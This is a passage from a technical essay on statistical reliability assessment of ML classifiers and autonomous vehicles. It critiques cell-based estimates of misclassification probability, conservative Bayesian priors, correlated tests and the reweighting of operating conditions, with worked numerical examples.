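The estimate can also be misleading when the recordings contain few separate journeys. If a robot stands in front of one sign for ten minutes while its camera takes ten images a second, the recording gains 6,000 nearly identical images. In a collection of 60,000, that view receives a tenth of the weight, although the robot may never stop there again. The bootstrap, which resamples single images, would show little uncertainty because nearly every new sample contains thousands of copies of the view. Resampling whole journeys would give a more realistic estimate of the variance.

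### One correct label per cell

If the cells are small enough, each should have a single correct label. In the Siemens data, the closest points with different labels are 0.008026 apart, so cells 0.008 wide would have separated them. Dong and colleagues left a margin by making the cells 0.004 wide, which produced 62,500 cells instead of 15,625.

Problems arise where classes meet. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly over the square and that a horizontal line separates the two classes without a gap. The line runs through a row of 250 cells, so each of these cells contains inputs from both classes. Dong and colleagues set the error rate of a mixed cell to 1, which would add 250 × 0.000016 = 0.004 to pmi, nearly as much as their whole estimate for the Siemens data.

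But the program can detect a mixed cell only if the cell contains labelled points from both classes. The cells are too small for this to happen with the data that determined r, so the program can detect mixed cells only as new data arrive. Until then, it gives each cell in the row a single label. A perfect classifier then appears to be wrong in up to half of each cell, which raises its estimated pmi by as much as 0.002.

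The error can also go the other way. In the fog example, a region of radius 0.1 around the picture of the 30 sign also contains the picture of the 80 sign. A classifier that reads both correctly would be scored wrong on the second, while one that always answers "30" would be scored as fully correct.

### Empty cells and the majority vote

The fourth assumption is that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. Dong and colleagues need it because most cells contain no labelled data. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Vock and colleagues, 2022) reused one of Dong and colleagues' data sets, with the same r as the Siemens example, and reported that it has 4,674 points. At least 92% of the 62,500 cells must therefore be empty. The problem is far larger with images, because MNIST's 70,000 digits can occupy at most 70,000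 of some 10²³⁶ cells.

With two classes, a classifier that does better than random guessing is right more than half the time, so the majority vote in an empty cell picks the correct label. With ten classes, a classifier can be right only 30% of the time and still do much better than guessing. If it gives the right answer for 30% of the points in a cell and the same wrong answer for 50%, the vote picks the wrong answer, and the program records an error rate of 50% when the true rate is 70%.

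In general, apart from sampling variation,

recorded error rate = 1 − (share of the most common answer) ≤ 1 − (share of the correct answer) = true error rate

The vote can therefore make a cell's estimated error rate too low but never too high, and the estimate can be zero even when every prediction in the cell is wrong.

The square with the horizontal border shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the classifier places the border 0.02 too low, which is the width of five cells. It mislabels everything between the true border and its own, so its pmi is 0.02. Its labels agree with one another in most of that strip and disagree only in the row of cells that its own border crosses, which adds at most 0.002 to the estimate. About 7% of the cells in the strip contain a labelled point that exposes the error, and they add about 0.0014. The estimate is therefore at most 0.0034, or about a sixth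 of the true value.

Smaller cells make the estimate worse. If the cells were half as wide, the crossed row would contribute at most 0.001, and fewer than 2% of them would contain a labelled point. The estimate would fall below 0.0015 even though the classifier had not changed. Siedel and colleagues object that it is unclear exactly what the calculated value represents. When most cells are empty, the value largely measures how much of the space lies next to the classifier's boundary, regardless of whether that boundary is in the right place.

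Dong and colleagues concede that the assumption is strong if the input space contains "failure regions" in which the classifier performs very badly. They suggest looking for such regions or paying people to label more data. Labelling enough data would be expensive. If inputs are spread evenly, about three labelled points per cell are needed for 95% of new inputs to fall into a labelled cell. For 62,500 cells, that means 187,500 labels, about 40 times as many as Siedel and colleagues had. An assessor with that many labels could use them as ordinary random tests. If the classifier made no errors, the rule of three would already give an upper bound of 0.000016 on its error rate.

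A fix that takes less work is to give each empty cell the label of the nearest labelled point. This label can still be wrong, but it doesn't depend on the classifier under test. In experiments by Siedel and colleagues, a classifier that copied the label of the nearest known point was more accurate than an ordinarily trained random forest, which combines many decision trees. Nearest labels would therefore have been a reasonable oracle for testing that forest.

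### The published bounds and the test error

Comparing the test errors and the estimates that Dong and colleagues published provides a check on the vote, if the test points follow the operational profile. Siemens Mobility supports this assumption for its simplified task, whose data it describes as independent, representative and correctly labelled.

The upper bound depends on whether the column that Dong and colleagues label as variances really contains standard deviations.

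| Data | Estimated pmi | Printed upper bound | Upper bound if the column contains variances | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 0.0049 | 0.0049 | 0.0088 | 0.0180 |
| Sparse data | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0156 | 0.0800 |
| Dense data | 0.0052 | 0.0053 | 0.0080 | 0.0079 |

For the Siemens data, the formula shows that the column can't contain variances. With a Gaussian bump and a bandwidth of 0.2, the fitted density never exceeds 1 / (2π × 0.2²) = 3.98, so no cell can have a weight above 0.000064. The variance from testing the cells is then at most 0.000064 × 0.0049, or about 0.0000003, even with only two test points per cell. The uncertainty in the weights adds far less. The printed value of 0.000004 is more than ten times too large for a variance but plausible for a standard deviation. The column heading is therefore probably wrong and the printed bound right, which leaves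 the test error at 3.7 times the bound.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between an error rate of 0.0180 and a pmi of 0.0049 unless the test set was very small. With 500 test points, the higher rate would mean nine errors. A classifier with a pmi of 0.0049 would make nine or more in only about one in 1,000 such tests.

The weights cannot explain the gap either, if the fitted profile is roughly right. The unweighted average of the cell errors is 0.0030. Even if every error occurred where the fitted density was at its maximum of 3.98, the weighted estimate would be only 0.0119. The recorded cell errors must therefore be too low, unless the true profile has a much sharper peak than the fitted one. The vote could easily have caused this. At average density, about 820 cells (1.3% of the total) that are wrong throughout but counted as correct would account for the whole difference.

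Dong and colleagues count robustness in the classifier's favor and describe their estimate as a middle point between the average cell error and the test error. They say the estimate reflects actual use, but the test error already does if the test points follow the operational profile.

Siedel and colleagues tested robustness more fairly, because they gave every altered point the same label as its original. Over 1,200 runs, their ordinary random forest mislabelled 0.47% of unaltered test points and 0.60% of points altered by up to r. After training with strong noise, the error rate was sometimes lower on the altered points, since some misclassified points lie so close to the decision boundary that a small shift corrects them. The largest such reduction was from 2.65% to 2.57%. Dong and colleagues assessed a different classifier, so the two studies' error rates are not comparable, but nothing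 in these results suggests that robustness could reduce an error rate by nearly three quarters.

### Uniform inputs within a cell

The program treats all points in a cell as equally likely when it measures the cell's error rate. In two dimensions, this matters little if the cells are small. The image version tests large regions around single images, whose size depends on r. But r describes how far apart the classes are, not how much noise a camera produces.

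Siedel and colleagues show how strongly the result depends on the size of the region. They tested two networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with added uniform noise and averaged the results over 20 runs. One network had ordinary training, and the other trained on images with noise of up to 0.07.

| Largest change per pixel | Errors, ordinary network | Errors, network trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
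| 0 | 8.3% | 11.4% |
| 0.01 | 8.5% | 11.3% |
| 0.03 | 10.8% | 11.0% |
| 0.05 | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| 0.07 | 23.3% | 10.1% |
| 0.106 (equal to r) | 40.7% | 11.7% |

The ordinary network is more reliable with a good camera and much less reliable with a very noisy one. With noise of the size that r suggests, its error rate is nearly five times its rate on unaltered photographs. Dong and colleagues' high pmi estimate of 0.32 for their own ordinary CIFAR-10 network is therefore plausible for noise of that size, but this does not show that a real camera would produce such noise.

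Uniform noise also misses changes that affect all pixels together, such as brighter light. Under the uniform distribution, the chance that all 784 pixels of an MNIST image get brighter at once is 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, so the test would almost certainly never include this case. If the classifier works with random specks but fails in bright light, the estimate will be too low.

Dong and colleagues expect the assumption to hold in most small cells, where they think the inputs differ only by noise. They accept that real variation, such as changing light, may follow another distribution, and their method lets an assessor substitute one. The assessor has to justify the choice in the safety case, ideally with measurements from the camera.

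### Independent estimates across cells

The variance formula treats the estimates for different cells as independent. For the Siemens data this makes the upper bound only 0.2% higher than the estimate, because the random errors of thousands of cells almost cancel out.

The random points tested in different cells are independent, but the weights are not. With a bandwidth of 0.2, each data point influences the density over a distance of 50 cells or more, so the weights of neighbouring cells are too high or too low together. Wrong labels also cluster. If the vote gives the wrong label in one cell of a misclassified strip, it probably does so in the next cell too.

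Suppose that m cells contribute equally to pmi, that each contribution has a relative standard error s, and that any two have a correlation of ρ. The relative standard error of the sum is then

s · √((1 + (m − 1) · ρ) / m)

If each of 600 cells has a relative standard error of 10%, the combined estimate has a relative standard error of 0.4% when the cells are independent, 3.2% when their correlation is only 0.1, and 10% when they are completely dependent. For an estimate of 0.0049, the corresponding 97.5% upper bounds are 0.0049, 0.0052 and 0.0059. Dependence can therefore make the published bound too tight, but even complete dependence leaves the upper bound well below the test error of 0.0180.

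Dong and colleagues say that they assume independence mainly to keep the mathematics tractable, and that other partition-based reliability models do the same. They suggest Bayesian methods that model the cells jointly. A simpler fix for the weights is to bootstrap the whole calculation by repeatedly resampling the data, refitting the density and recomputing pmi. The spread of the results then includes the effect of dependence between neighbouring weights, but not the effect of wrong labels.

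### Small errors in the component estimates

For images, the variance formula includes only the uncertainty from sampling k regions out of n. Dong and colleagues defend this for cases where the estimators of the weights and error rates are fairly reliable and k is much smaller than n. But their final MNIST figures use 70,000 draws, equal to the number of images in the collection, and their CIFAR-10 figures use 25,000 draws from 60,000 images. Drawing more regions reduces the sampling uncertainty but not a systematic error in the components.

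Inaccurate estimates of a region's error rate often have little effect on pmi. For the region around one MNIST digit, multilevel splitting estimated an error rate of 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. Even if the true value were a million times higher, the region would add practically nothing to pmi. Regions with high error rates, such as one around a CIFAR-10 photograph with an estimated rate of 0.42, matter far more, and ordinary sampling can measure those rates accurately.

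The weights are a greater concern. The autoencoder for CIFAR-10 describes each photograph with 16 numbers. Splitting the range of each number in half gives 65,536 boxes, which is more than the number of photographs, so some boxes must be empty. Kernel density estimation fills these gaps by smoothing, which can move weight to places where no inputs occur. Suppose all inputs in a unit square lie in a horizontal strip 0.1 high, and the bandwidth is 0.2. The fitted density inside the strip is about a fifth of the true density. If all recorded errors occur in the strip, the estimated pmi will also be about a fifth of its true value. The bootstrap doesn't reveal this error because it smooths every new sample the same way.

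Checking the fit on held-out data would reveal the mistake in two dimensions, but with 16 numbers per image, the data may be too sparse for a reliable check. An assessor can at least repeat the calculation with several bandwidths and autoencoders. If the results differ by more than the stated uncertainty, the components' errors are not negligible. The 2021 and 2023 versions of the model gave estimates for MNIST that differ by a factor of 77, which sampling error could not explain.

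### What the autoencoder leaves out

An autoencoder makes it feasible to estimate the weights of images, but Zhao and colleagues note that it does not reduce the number of cells that need testing. The 2023 version avoids this problem by testing only regions around decoded images, so its estimate covers only the kinds of image the decoder can produce.

The underwater robot's autoencoder reduced each image to eight numbers. Dong and colleagues report that the decoded images keep the essential features and blur the less important background. That may be true of large objects close to the camera. But a typical autoencoder learns to reproduce all pixels about equally well, whether or not they matter for the label. A distant object of 20 × 20 pixels fills only 0.6% of a 256 × 256 image, so the autoencoder can lose it with little increase in its training error. The classifier is also likely to get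 such an object wrong.

The decoded image may even differ so much from the original that the robustness test does not cover the original. The underwater autoencoder had an average reconstruction loss of 0.003 on test images. If this is the usual mean squared error on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a typical value is off by √0.003, or about 0.055. The robustness tests changed each value by at most 0.06, so unless the error is spread almost evenly over all 196,608 values, some are off by more than the tests allowed, and the original photograph lies outside the region tested around its decoded copy.

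The compressed space also has no guaranteed distance between classes. A gas tank and a gas canister may differ clearly in the photographs but receive almost the same eight numbers. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that r is hard to estimate in either space and that building the list of regions from the data can introduce bias. They recommend checking the list and rebuilding it if necessary. Their variance formula does not include this bias because it covers only the choice of regions from the list.

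An assessor can check for part of the bias by running the classifier on the labelled photographs and on their decoded copies. If it makes fewer errors on the copies, the tests start from images that are too easy, and the estimated pmi is probably too low. Testing altered versions of the original photographs avoids this problem, and the autoencoder is then needed only for the weights.

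## Can evidence from before testing reduce the number of tests?

The rule of three requires about 3,000 failure-free tests to support a pmi below 0.001, however carefully the developers built the classifier. Bayesian inference lets an assessor take the developers' work into account by stating how plausible each failure rate is before the tests, then revising that judgement using the results. Good evidence from before testing can greatly reduce the number of tests needed, but an unjustified belief reduces it just as much.

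### Updating a belief with test results

Suppose, using invented figures, that a manufacturer has trained 1,000 sign classifiers. Of these, 900 are good, with a pmi of 0.0001, and 100 are bad, with a pmi of 0.001, but nobody knows which is which. An assessor picks one at random and runs 830 random tests without an error. A good classifier has a 92% chance of passing all 830 tests and a bad one has a 44% chance, so if all 1,000 were tested this way, about 828 good classifiers and 44 bad ones would pass. The tests therefore raise the chance that the chosen classifier is good from 90% to 828/872, or 95%.

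In practice the unknown rate x can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a density f(x), the prior, describes how plausible each value is. After n failure-free tests, the confidence that the rate is at most p is

confidence = ∫₀ᵖ (1 − x)ⁿ f(x) dx / ∫₀¹ (1 − x)ⁿ f(x) dx

Each rate counts according to its prior plausibility multiplied by (1 − x)ⁿ, the chance that a classifier with that rate passes every test.

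This kind of confidence is the probability that the classifier meets the limit, given the prior, unlike the 95% in the rule of three. In the example, a bad classifier passes 44% of the time, so the conclusion holds only because bad classifiers were rare to begin with.

### How a convenient prior can mislead

Assessors often choose a prior from a family that keeps the formulas simple, such as the Beta distributions. The simplest of these is the uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible. It gives 95% confidence in a pmi below 0.001 after 2,994 error-free tests, one fewer than the classical formula. The uniform prior implies that a classifier will on average be wrong half the time, but it is less cautious than this suggests because most of its weight lies on rates such as 0.2 or 0.7, which a few dozen successes rule out. Only 0.1% of its weight lies on rates between 0.001 and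 0.002, which are much harder to rule out.

Suppose that two assessors are both 90% confident that the pmi is at most 0.0001 and know nothing more. The first spreads the remaining 10% evenly over all higher rates, and the second places it just above 0.001. Before any tests, both are about 90% confident that the pmi is below 0.001. After only 100 failure-free tests, the first is 99.9% confident and the second is 90.8% confident. They have the same evidence, so the difference comes entirely from how they chose to distribute the 10%.

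Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a complete prior usually contains unjustified assumptions. These do little harm when there is enough data to outweigh the prior, but the conclusion depends heavily on these assumptions when there are few or no failures.

### The least favourable prior

Bishop and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference in 2011. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, rather than a complete prior distribution, and the method finds the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs can give.

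The simplest useful belief is a confidence θ that the failure rate is at most e, a goal stricter than the limit p that the assessor wants to demonstrate. Confidence in p after n failure-free tests has the form A / (A + B), where A adds up the contributions of all rates up to p and B those of all rates above p. Since (1 − x)ⁿ falls as x rises, three choices make the result as small as possible:

1. Put the whole probability θ at e, the highest rate the belief allows. This makes a clean run as unlikely as it can be for a good classifier.
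2. Put nothing between e and p, because those rates would count in the classifier's favour.
3. Put the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where a bad classifier is most likely to pass.

The least favourable prior therefore has only two points, and

confidence = θ(1 − e)ⁿ / [θ(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With θ = 0.9, e = 0.0001 and p = 0.001, this is exactly the example of the 1,000 classifiers, so 830 tests give 95% confidence. The classical formula requires 2,995. To reach a confidence c in general, the tester needs

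n ≥ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / ln[(1 − e) / (1 − p)]

The table gives the number of failure-free tests for 95% confidence in a pmi of at most 0.001.

| Prior confidence θ | Goal e | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 5,710 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 3,270 |
| 0.8 | 0.0001 | 1,731 |
| 0.9 | 0.0001 | 830 |
| 0.9 | 0.0005 | 1,494 |
| 0.9 | 0.0009 | 7,466 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | no number is enough |

If the prior confidence θ is below about 56%, the method requires more tests than the classical formula. The goal e matters as much as θ. When e equals the limit p, the good and the bad classifier fail equally often, so the powers in the formula cancel and the confidence stays at θ after any number of tests. If p is stricter than e, the guaranteed confidence is zero, because the classifier's true failure rate could lie between the two.

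The least favourable prior also depends on the claim. Suppose the assessor wants to know the expected pmi after 100 failure-free tests, with θ = 0.9 and e = 0.0001 as before. The two-point prior above gives 0.00018, but moving the 10% probability from just above 0.001 to about 0.01 gives 0.00049, which is the worst case. Zhao and colleagues warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different claim, because any error will make the result too optimistic.

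### Road tests of self-driving cars

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, extended the method to tests with failures and applied it to Kalra and Paddock's question about self-driving cars. They assumed that developers aim for a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles. An assessor who is only 10% confident before testing needs 476 million.

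The distances are much shorter for vehicles with modest targets. For a vehicle that inspects offshore rigs, Zhao and colleagues consider a limit of one failure per 1,000 miles and a goal of one per 10,000. The worked example uses the same figures, so 830 failure-free miles are enough with 90% prior confidence.

The 90% would be hard to defend for a neural network alone. Zhao and colleagues would base it largely on a separate safety system, for example one that brings the car to a safe stop. Such a system can be simple enough for conventional verification and need not contain machine learning. This supports a belief about the whole car, but it is not evidence about the pmi of the classifier inside it.

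### What a failure does

When tests produce failures, the method also needs a lower bound on the failure rate, which is the lowest rate that current technology could achieve. Zhao and colleagues set it at one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre or an engine can fail even if the software is perfect.

Zhao and colleagues used this bound, with 90% prior confidence, to calculate the distance needed to show a death rate below 4.12 per billion miles after one death. The conservative method requires 3.88 billion miles, and a uniform prior requires 1.15 billion. After 43 deaths, with a limit of 8.72 per billion miles, the conservative method requires 78.9 billion miles and the uniform prior requires 6.4 billion.

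The least favourable prior changes after a failure. In these examples, the 90% probability moves from the goal down to the lower bound, where even one death would be almost impossible. The death then suggests that the car belongs to the other 10%, so the prior belief that the car is extremely safe now weakens the case for its safety.

The same happens with the classifier. Suppose its pmi cannot be below one in a million. One error among the tests then raises the number needed from 830 to about 7,660, while the classical number rises from 2,995 to about 4,740. If the lower bound were one in 100,000, about 5,400 tests would be enough with one error. If the lower bound were zero, one error would permanently reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero, because the entire 90% could be the probability that the classifier is perfect, which the error rules out. An assessor who expects errors therefore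 has to justify the lower bound as carefully as θ.

The kind of failure also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* considers a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's planned movement. Some logs count the monitor's errors without separating needless interventions from missed dangers, and even assessors who try to use these logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

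### Priors given by intervals

An assessor may be able to say more than one thing about the failure rate, for example how likely it is to lie in each of several intervals. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates, for any number of intervals, the lowest probability that the software will handle its next m demands without failure. The prior that gives this lowest probability puts all of each interval's probability at a single point, usually one of the interval's ends.

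Salako and Muhammad compared this method with a 1997 analysis by Littlewood and Wright, which used the uniform prior. Under that prior, 4,602 failure-free demands give a 99% probability that the next 46 will also succeed. If they kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges of the failure probability (0 to 0.000001, 0.000001 to 0.0001, and 0.0001 to 1), reaching the same 99% probability required 46,861 failure-free demands.

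The uniform prior puts 99.99% of its weight in the top interval. The worst case puts all of that weight at a failure rate of about 0.00024, which thousands of successes do not rule out. Roughly nine tenths of the required testing therefore replaces the assumption that the weight is spread evenly over the interval. After one failure, the requirement is 9,229 demands with the uniform prior and 52,320 with the intervals. After nine failures, it is 46,239 and 245,460, so the ratio falls from ten with no failures to about five with nine.

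Dividing the range into more intervals brings the result closer to ordinary Bayesian inference, but the assessor has to justify the probability of each added interval. Two intervals are not enough if the record contains failures. The worst prior can then place one interval's probability on a system that never fails, which the failures rule out, and the other's on a system that almost always fails. The guaranteed probability of future success is then zero, however many successes the record contains.

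### If the tests may not be independent

All these formulas assume independent tests. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) instead let the assessor state a degree of doubt about this. They use a model by Jerome Klotz with two unknowns: the failure rate x and the chance λ that a failure follows directly on a failure. The chance of n successes in a row is

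(1 − x) · (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals x, the tests are independent and the expression reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is larger, failures cluster. If λ = 1, all tests have the same outcome, and the chance of no failures is 1 − x for any n. A classifier with a pmi of 0.001 would then have a 99.9% chance of passing a million tests.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, combine this model with the belief that the rate is at most e with confidence θ. Let φ be the assessor's prior probability that outcomes are positively correlated. If φ is no larger than 1 − θ and the assessor rules out negative correlation, the worst case is

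confidence = θ(1 − e)ⁿ / [θ(1 − e)ⁿ + φ(1 − p) + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The middle term in the denominator does not shrink as n grows. For θ = 0.9, e = 0.0001 and p = 0.001, the formula gives these results:

| Failure-free tests | No doubt about independence | φ = 1% | φ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% | 92.3% |
| 4,400 | 99.8% | 98.1% | 92.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 97.1% | 86.9% |
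| 20,000 | over 99.99% | 92.4% | 70.9% |
| 50,000 | over 99.99% | 37.8% | 10.8% |

A doubt of 1% raises the number of failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence from 830 to 1,008. But confidence peaks at about 4,400 tests and then falls. With a doubt of 5%, confidence never exceeds 92.9%, so no number of failure-free tests is enough for a 95% claim.

More successes can reduce confidence because 50,000 in a row are unlikely even for a classifier with a pmi of 0.0001, and the assessor has claimed nothing better than that. A run that long raises the possibility that the tests were all easy or that the oracle missed errors.

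Salako and Zhao proved that when the prior is a continuous density, any doubt about positive correlation, however small, eventually reduces confidence to zero. Doubt about negative correlation, where a failure makes another less likely, had no visible effect in their examples. They found an exception for software that may be free of faults, such as a simple protection system in a nuclear power plant. If e is 0, confidence in the example with 1% doubt keeps rising towards 98.9%. This exception would rarely apply to a neural network that reads road signs, because few assessors could claim that it never makes a mistake.

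A few failures can help in the long run because a record with both successes and failures rules out λ = 1. Confidence can then approach certainty as further successes accumulate. This takes far more testing, and it does not work if the prior doubt about correlation is too strong. If the failures are isolated, confidence stays at zero whenever φ is at least as large as θ.

Assuming independence is a reasonable approximation when φ is very small and the number of tests is moderate, but it can greatly affect strong claims. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system passes 100,000 tests and the goal e is 0.00001. The 99% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.000047 if the tests are certainly independent and 0.1 if φ is 0.35%. Testers can keep φ low by drawing each image from a separate journey and checking the oracle against an independent source, but not by running more tests of the same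 kind.

### Where could the prior confidence come from?

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, propose drawing the prior from every stage of a network's development. They divide its error rate into three parts:

pmi = Bayes error + approximation error + estimation error

The Bayes error is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have, because some inputs are ambiguous. The approximation error is what the best network of the chosen design would add to this. The estimation error is what the trained network adds beyond that best network. Better data preparation, design and training are meant to reduce different parts of the total error. Zhao and colleagues suggest that good development can justify some confidence that the approximation and estimation errors are zero.

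The division helps organise the evidence, but it does not yet produce a value for θ. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that linking most development activities to the error rate is an open problem. The Bayes error could help set the lower bound that the method needs after a failure. For example, if one image in 100,000 is too blurred for any classifier to do better than guess between two signs, no classifier can have a pmi below 0.000005.

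Their worked example uses formal verification. Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed along a line. A program proves that the network's label stays the same within a certain distance of each known example. If the labels there are correct, errors can occur only on the uncovered part of the line, which is a fraction e of its length. The assessor sets θ based on how much they trust the verification program and the labels.

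This works in one dimension, but even in two dimensions the proofs cover too little. The data set that Siedel and colleagues reused has 4,674 points in a square with sides of length 1, and r is about 0.004. If each proof covers a square of side 2r around its point, together they cover at most 30% of the area, so e is at least 0.7 for evenly spread inputs. The limit has to be above e, so no number of tests could support a limit of 0.001. For images, the covered share is practically zero.

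The cell model gives much lower estimates of e. But its estimate for the Siemens data was far below the test error, so an assessor who had adopted it as a goal with 90% confidence would have started with a belief that the test data contradicted. Errors in the prior carry over into the conclusion unless there are enough later tests to expose them.

Evidence can also come from earlier products. For a system with verified safety functions, Zhao, Salako and colleagues would start with the fraction of similar systems that passed similar verification and later proved free of safety faults. They would reduce that fraction somewhat to allow for doubts about the data, and raise it if the new system also runs without failure in simulation. Past operation of the same system can also count, as in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), provided the assessor can argue that the new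 conditions are no harder. Evidence already used to set θ must not be counted again among the n tests.

### Does anyone have a track record for such beliefs?

Nobody has checked whether assessors who are 90% confident in a neural network are right 90% of the time. If they are overconfident before testing, they will still be overconfident after a classifier passes. Suppose that only half of the classifiers developed in a certain way meet the goal of 0.0001, and the rest have a pmi of 0.001. Of those that pass 830 tests, only 68% meet the goal, but an assessor who was 90% confident before testing would calculate 95%.

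Building a track record would take almost 870,000 tests. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such networks meet the goal, the developers would need 29 networks that all meet it, and showing that one network has a pmi below 0.0001 takes 29,956 failure-free tests. Some of these results could come from networks in service, but only if someone labels the images. Training methods may also change before the record is complete.

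Zhao, Banks and colleagues concede that determining θ rigorously is an open challenge, but argue that every safety case depends on someone's confidence in its claims, whether or not anyone expresses that confidence as a number. To determine θ, they propose established methods for questioning experts and a repository of past networks with their development histories.

This reply is a fair defence of the method, but it does not justify any particular number. Stating θ openly lets a reviewer change it. The table shows that for someone who accepts only 50%, the claim needs 3,270 tests instead of 830. If the developers can run that many, the dispute over θ hardly matters and they may as well run them. For a learned classifier without a track record, running the extra tests is usually the safer choice.

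Modest confidence may still be enough to justify limited early operation. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of a new type of airliner, which may make 100 million flights or more over its lifetime but only about 1,000 test flights before certification. The test flights cannot support a prediction for the whole lifetime, but together with confidence from the development process, they may support one for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they support a prediction for the next six months with a larger fleet. Introducing a new self-driving car gradually in the same way could limit the risk, although passengers in the first period would still rely on the prior.

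### Language models

In 2025, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied the idea of using many priors to language models. They report the range of results that a set of priors produces, whereas conservative Bayesian inference reports one worst case. For example, suppose a coin shows heads 3 times in 10 throws. A single Beta prior with both parameters equal to 2 gives an estimated chance of heads of 5/14, or 0.36. If each parameter can lie anywhere from 1 to 3, the estimate ranges from 0.29 to 0.43. (The paper gives 0.31 to 0.38, which does not follow from its formula.) For language models, the set contains only priors of a particular mathematical form, so the range may miss the worst prior consistent with the evidence. An earlier Bayesian method, HiBayES, uses a single set of uninformative priors and cannot include what users already know about a model. The new method assumes that tasks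 are independent, which is reasonable if each one starts in a fresh session. It does not cover long conversations or agents that carry information from one task to the next, where an early mistake can cause later ones.

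## What happens to the estimate when the conditions or the software change?

A confidence bound on pmi describes one version of a classifier under one operational profile, and both change in service. If a fleet starts driving more at night, only the weights in the sum for pmi change, so an assessor can often repeat the calculation with new weights. If a city puts up signs of a new design, the classifier receives inputs whose error rate nobody has measured. If the manufacturer retrains the classifier, some or all of the error rates change.

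### A new mix of familiar conditions

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, argues that assessors of self-driving cars should stop treating all miles as alike. Popov divides the design domain into operating conditions, such as motorway driving in rain, and writes the accident rate per mile as

rate = Σ ψᵢ · θᵢ

where ψᵢ is the share of miles in condition i and θᵢ the accident rate there. This is the same sum as for the classifier by day and at night, but here both factors are uncertain, and new data update each of them separately.

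Each θᵢ has a Beta distribution with parameters α and β and mean α / (α + β). After N miles with r accidents, the parameters become α + r and β + N − r. For the shares, Popov uses a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertain shares that add up to 1. It has one parameter for each condition, which works like a count of miles already driven in that condition. A condition's expected share is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters, and each new mile in that condition adds 1 to its parameter.

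In Popov's invented example, five cars drive a total of 500 miles under five conditions without an accident:

| Condition | Expected share before | Expected accident rate before | Miles driven | Expected share after | Expected accident rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.00664 | 127 | 22.8% | 0.00467 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.00249 | 123 | 22.2% | 0.00216 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.00133 | 109 | 24.8% | 0.00124 |
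| 4 | 30% | 0.00200 | 76 | 17.7% | 0.00186 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.00249 | 65 | 12.5% | 0.00215 |
| All | 100% | 0.00229 | 500 | 100% | 0.00245 |

The estimated rate falls in every condition, as it should after accident-free driving, but the overall rate rises by 7% because the cars drove much more than expected in condition 1, the most dangerous one. The change in the share of driving done in each condition would alone raise the overall rate to 0.00307, but the accident-free driving lowers it to 0.00245.

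The probability that the accident rate is at most 0.002 rises from 41% to 56% in a model that lumps all the miles together, but falls to 36% in the multi-condition model.

### Are test routes evidence about future use?

Popov's arithmetic is correct, but whether the shares should change depends on who chose the routes. If customers did, the 500 miles are evidence about how people will use the cars. If the developers chose them to test the cars under difficult conditions, the miles are not evidence about future use, and the shares should stay as they were. With the original shares, the updated rates give an overall rate of 0.00195, 15% lower than before the test.

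Updating the shares from test routes would also lower the estimate when the tests are easy. If the cars had driven all 500 miles in condition 3, the safest one, the estimate would fall to 0.00119, about half its original value. With the original shares, it would be 0.00216. Popov warns that many miles in easy conditions don't show that a car is ready for the road, but an assessor who applies the updating rule to test routes would give those miles too much weight.

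The size of the shift also depends on how firmly the assessor believes in the original mix. Popov's parameters add up to 100, so 500 new miles easily outweigh them. If they added up to 10,000 in the same proportions, the overall rate would be 0.00198.

The lumped model is still inadequate because it gives the same answer for 500 miles on an empty motorway and 500 miles in a crowded city. A sensible compromise is to keep a separate rate for each condition and update each condition's share only with data from real use.

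Popov treats the separate rates as independent, so accident-free miles in rain have no effect on the estimate for dry roads. The lumped model in effect assumes the opposite extreme, that a mile in one condition is equally good evidence about every condition. One fault can cause accidents in several conditions, so miles in one condition probably provide some evidence about the others, but less than the lumped model assumes. Popov suggests modelling the dependence between the rates but leaves the choice of its strength to later work.

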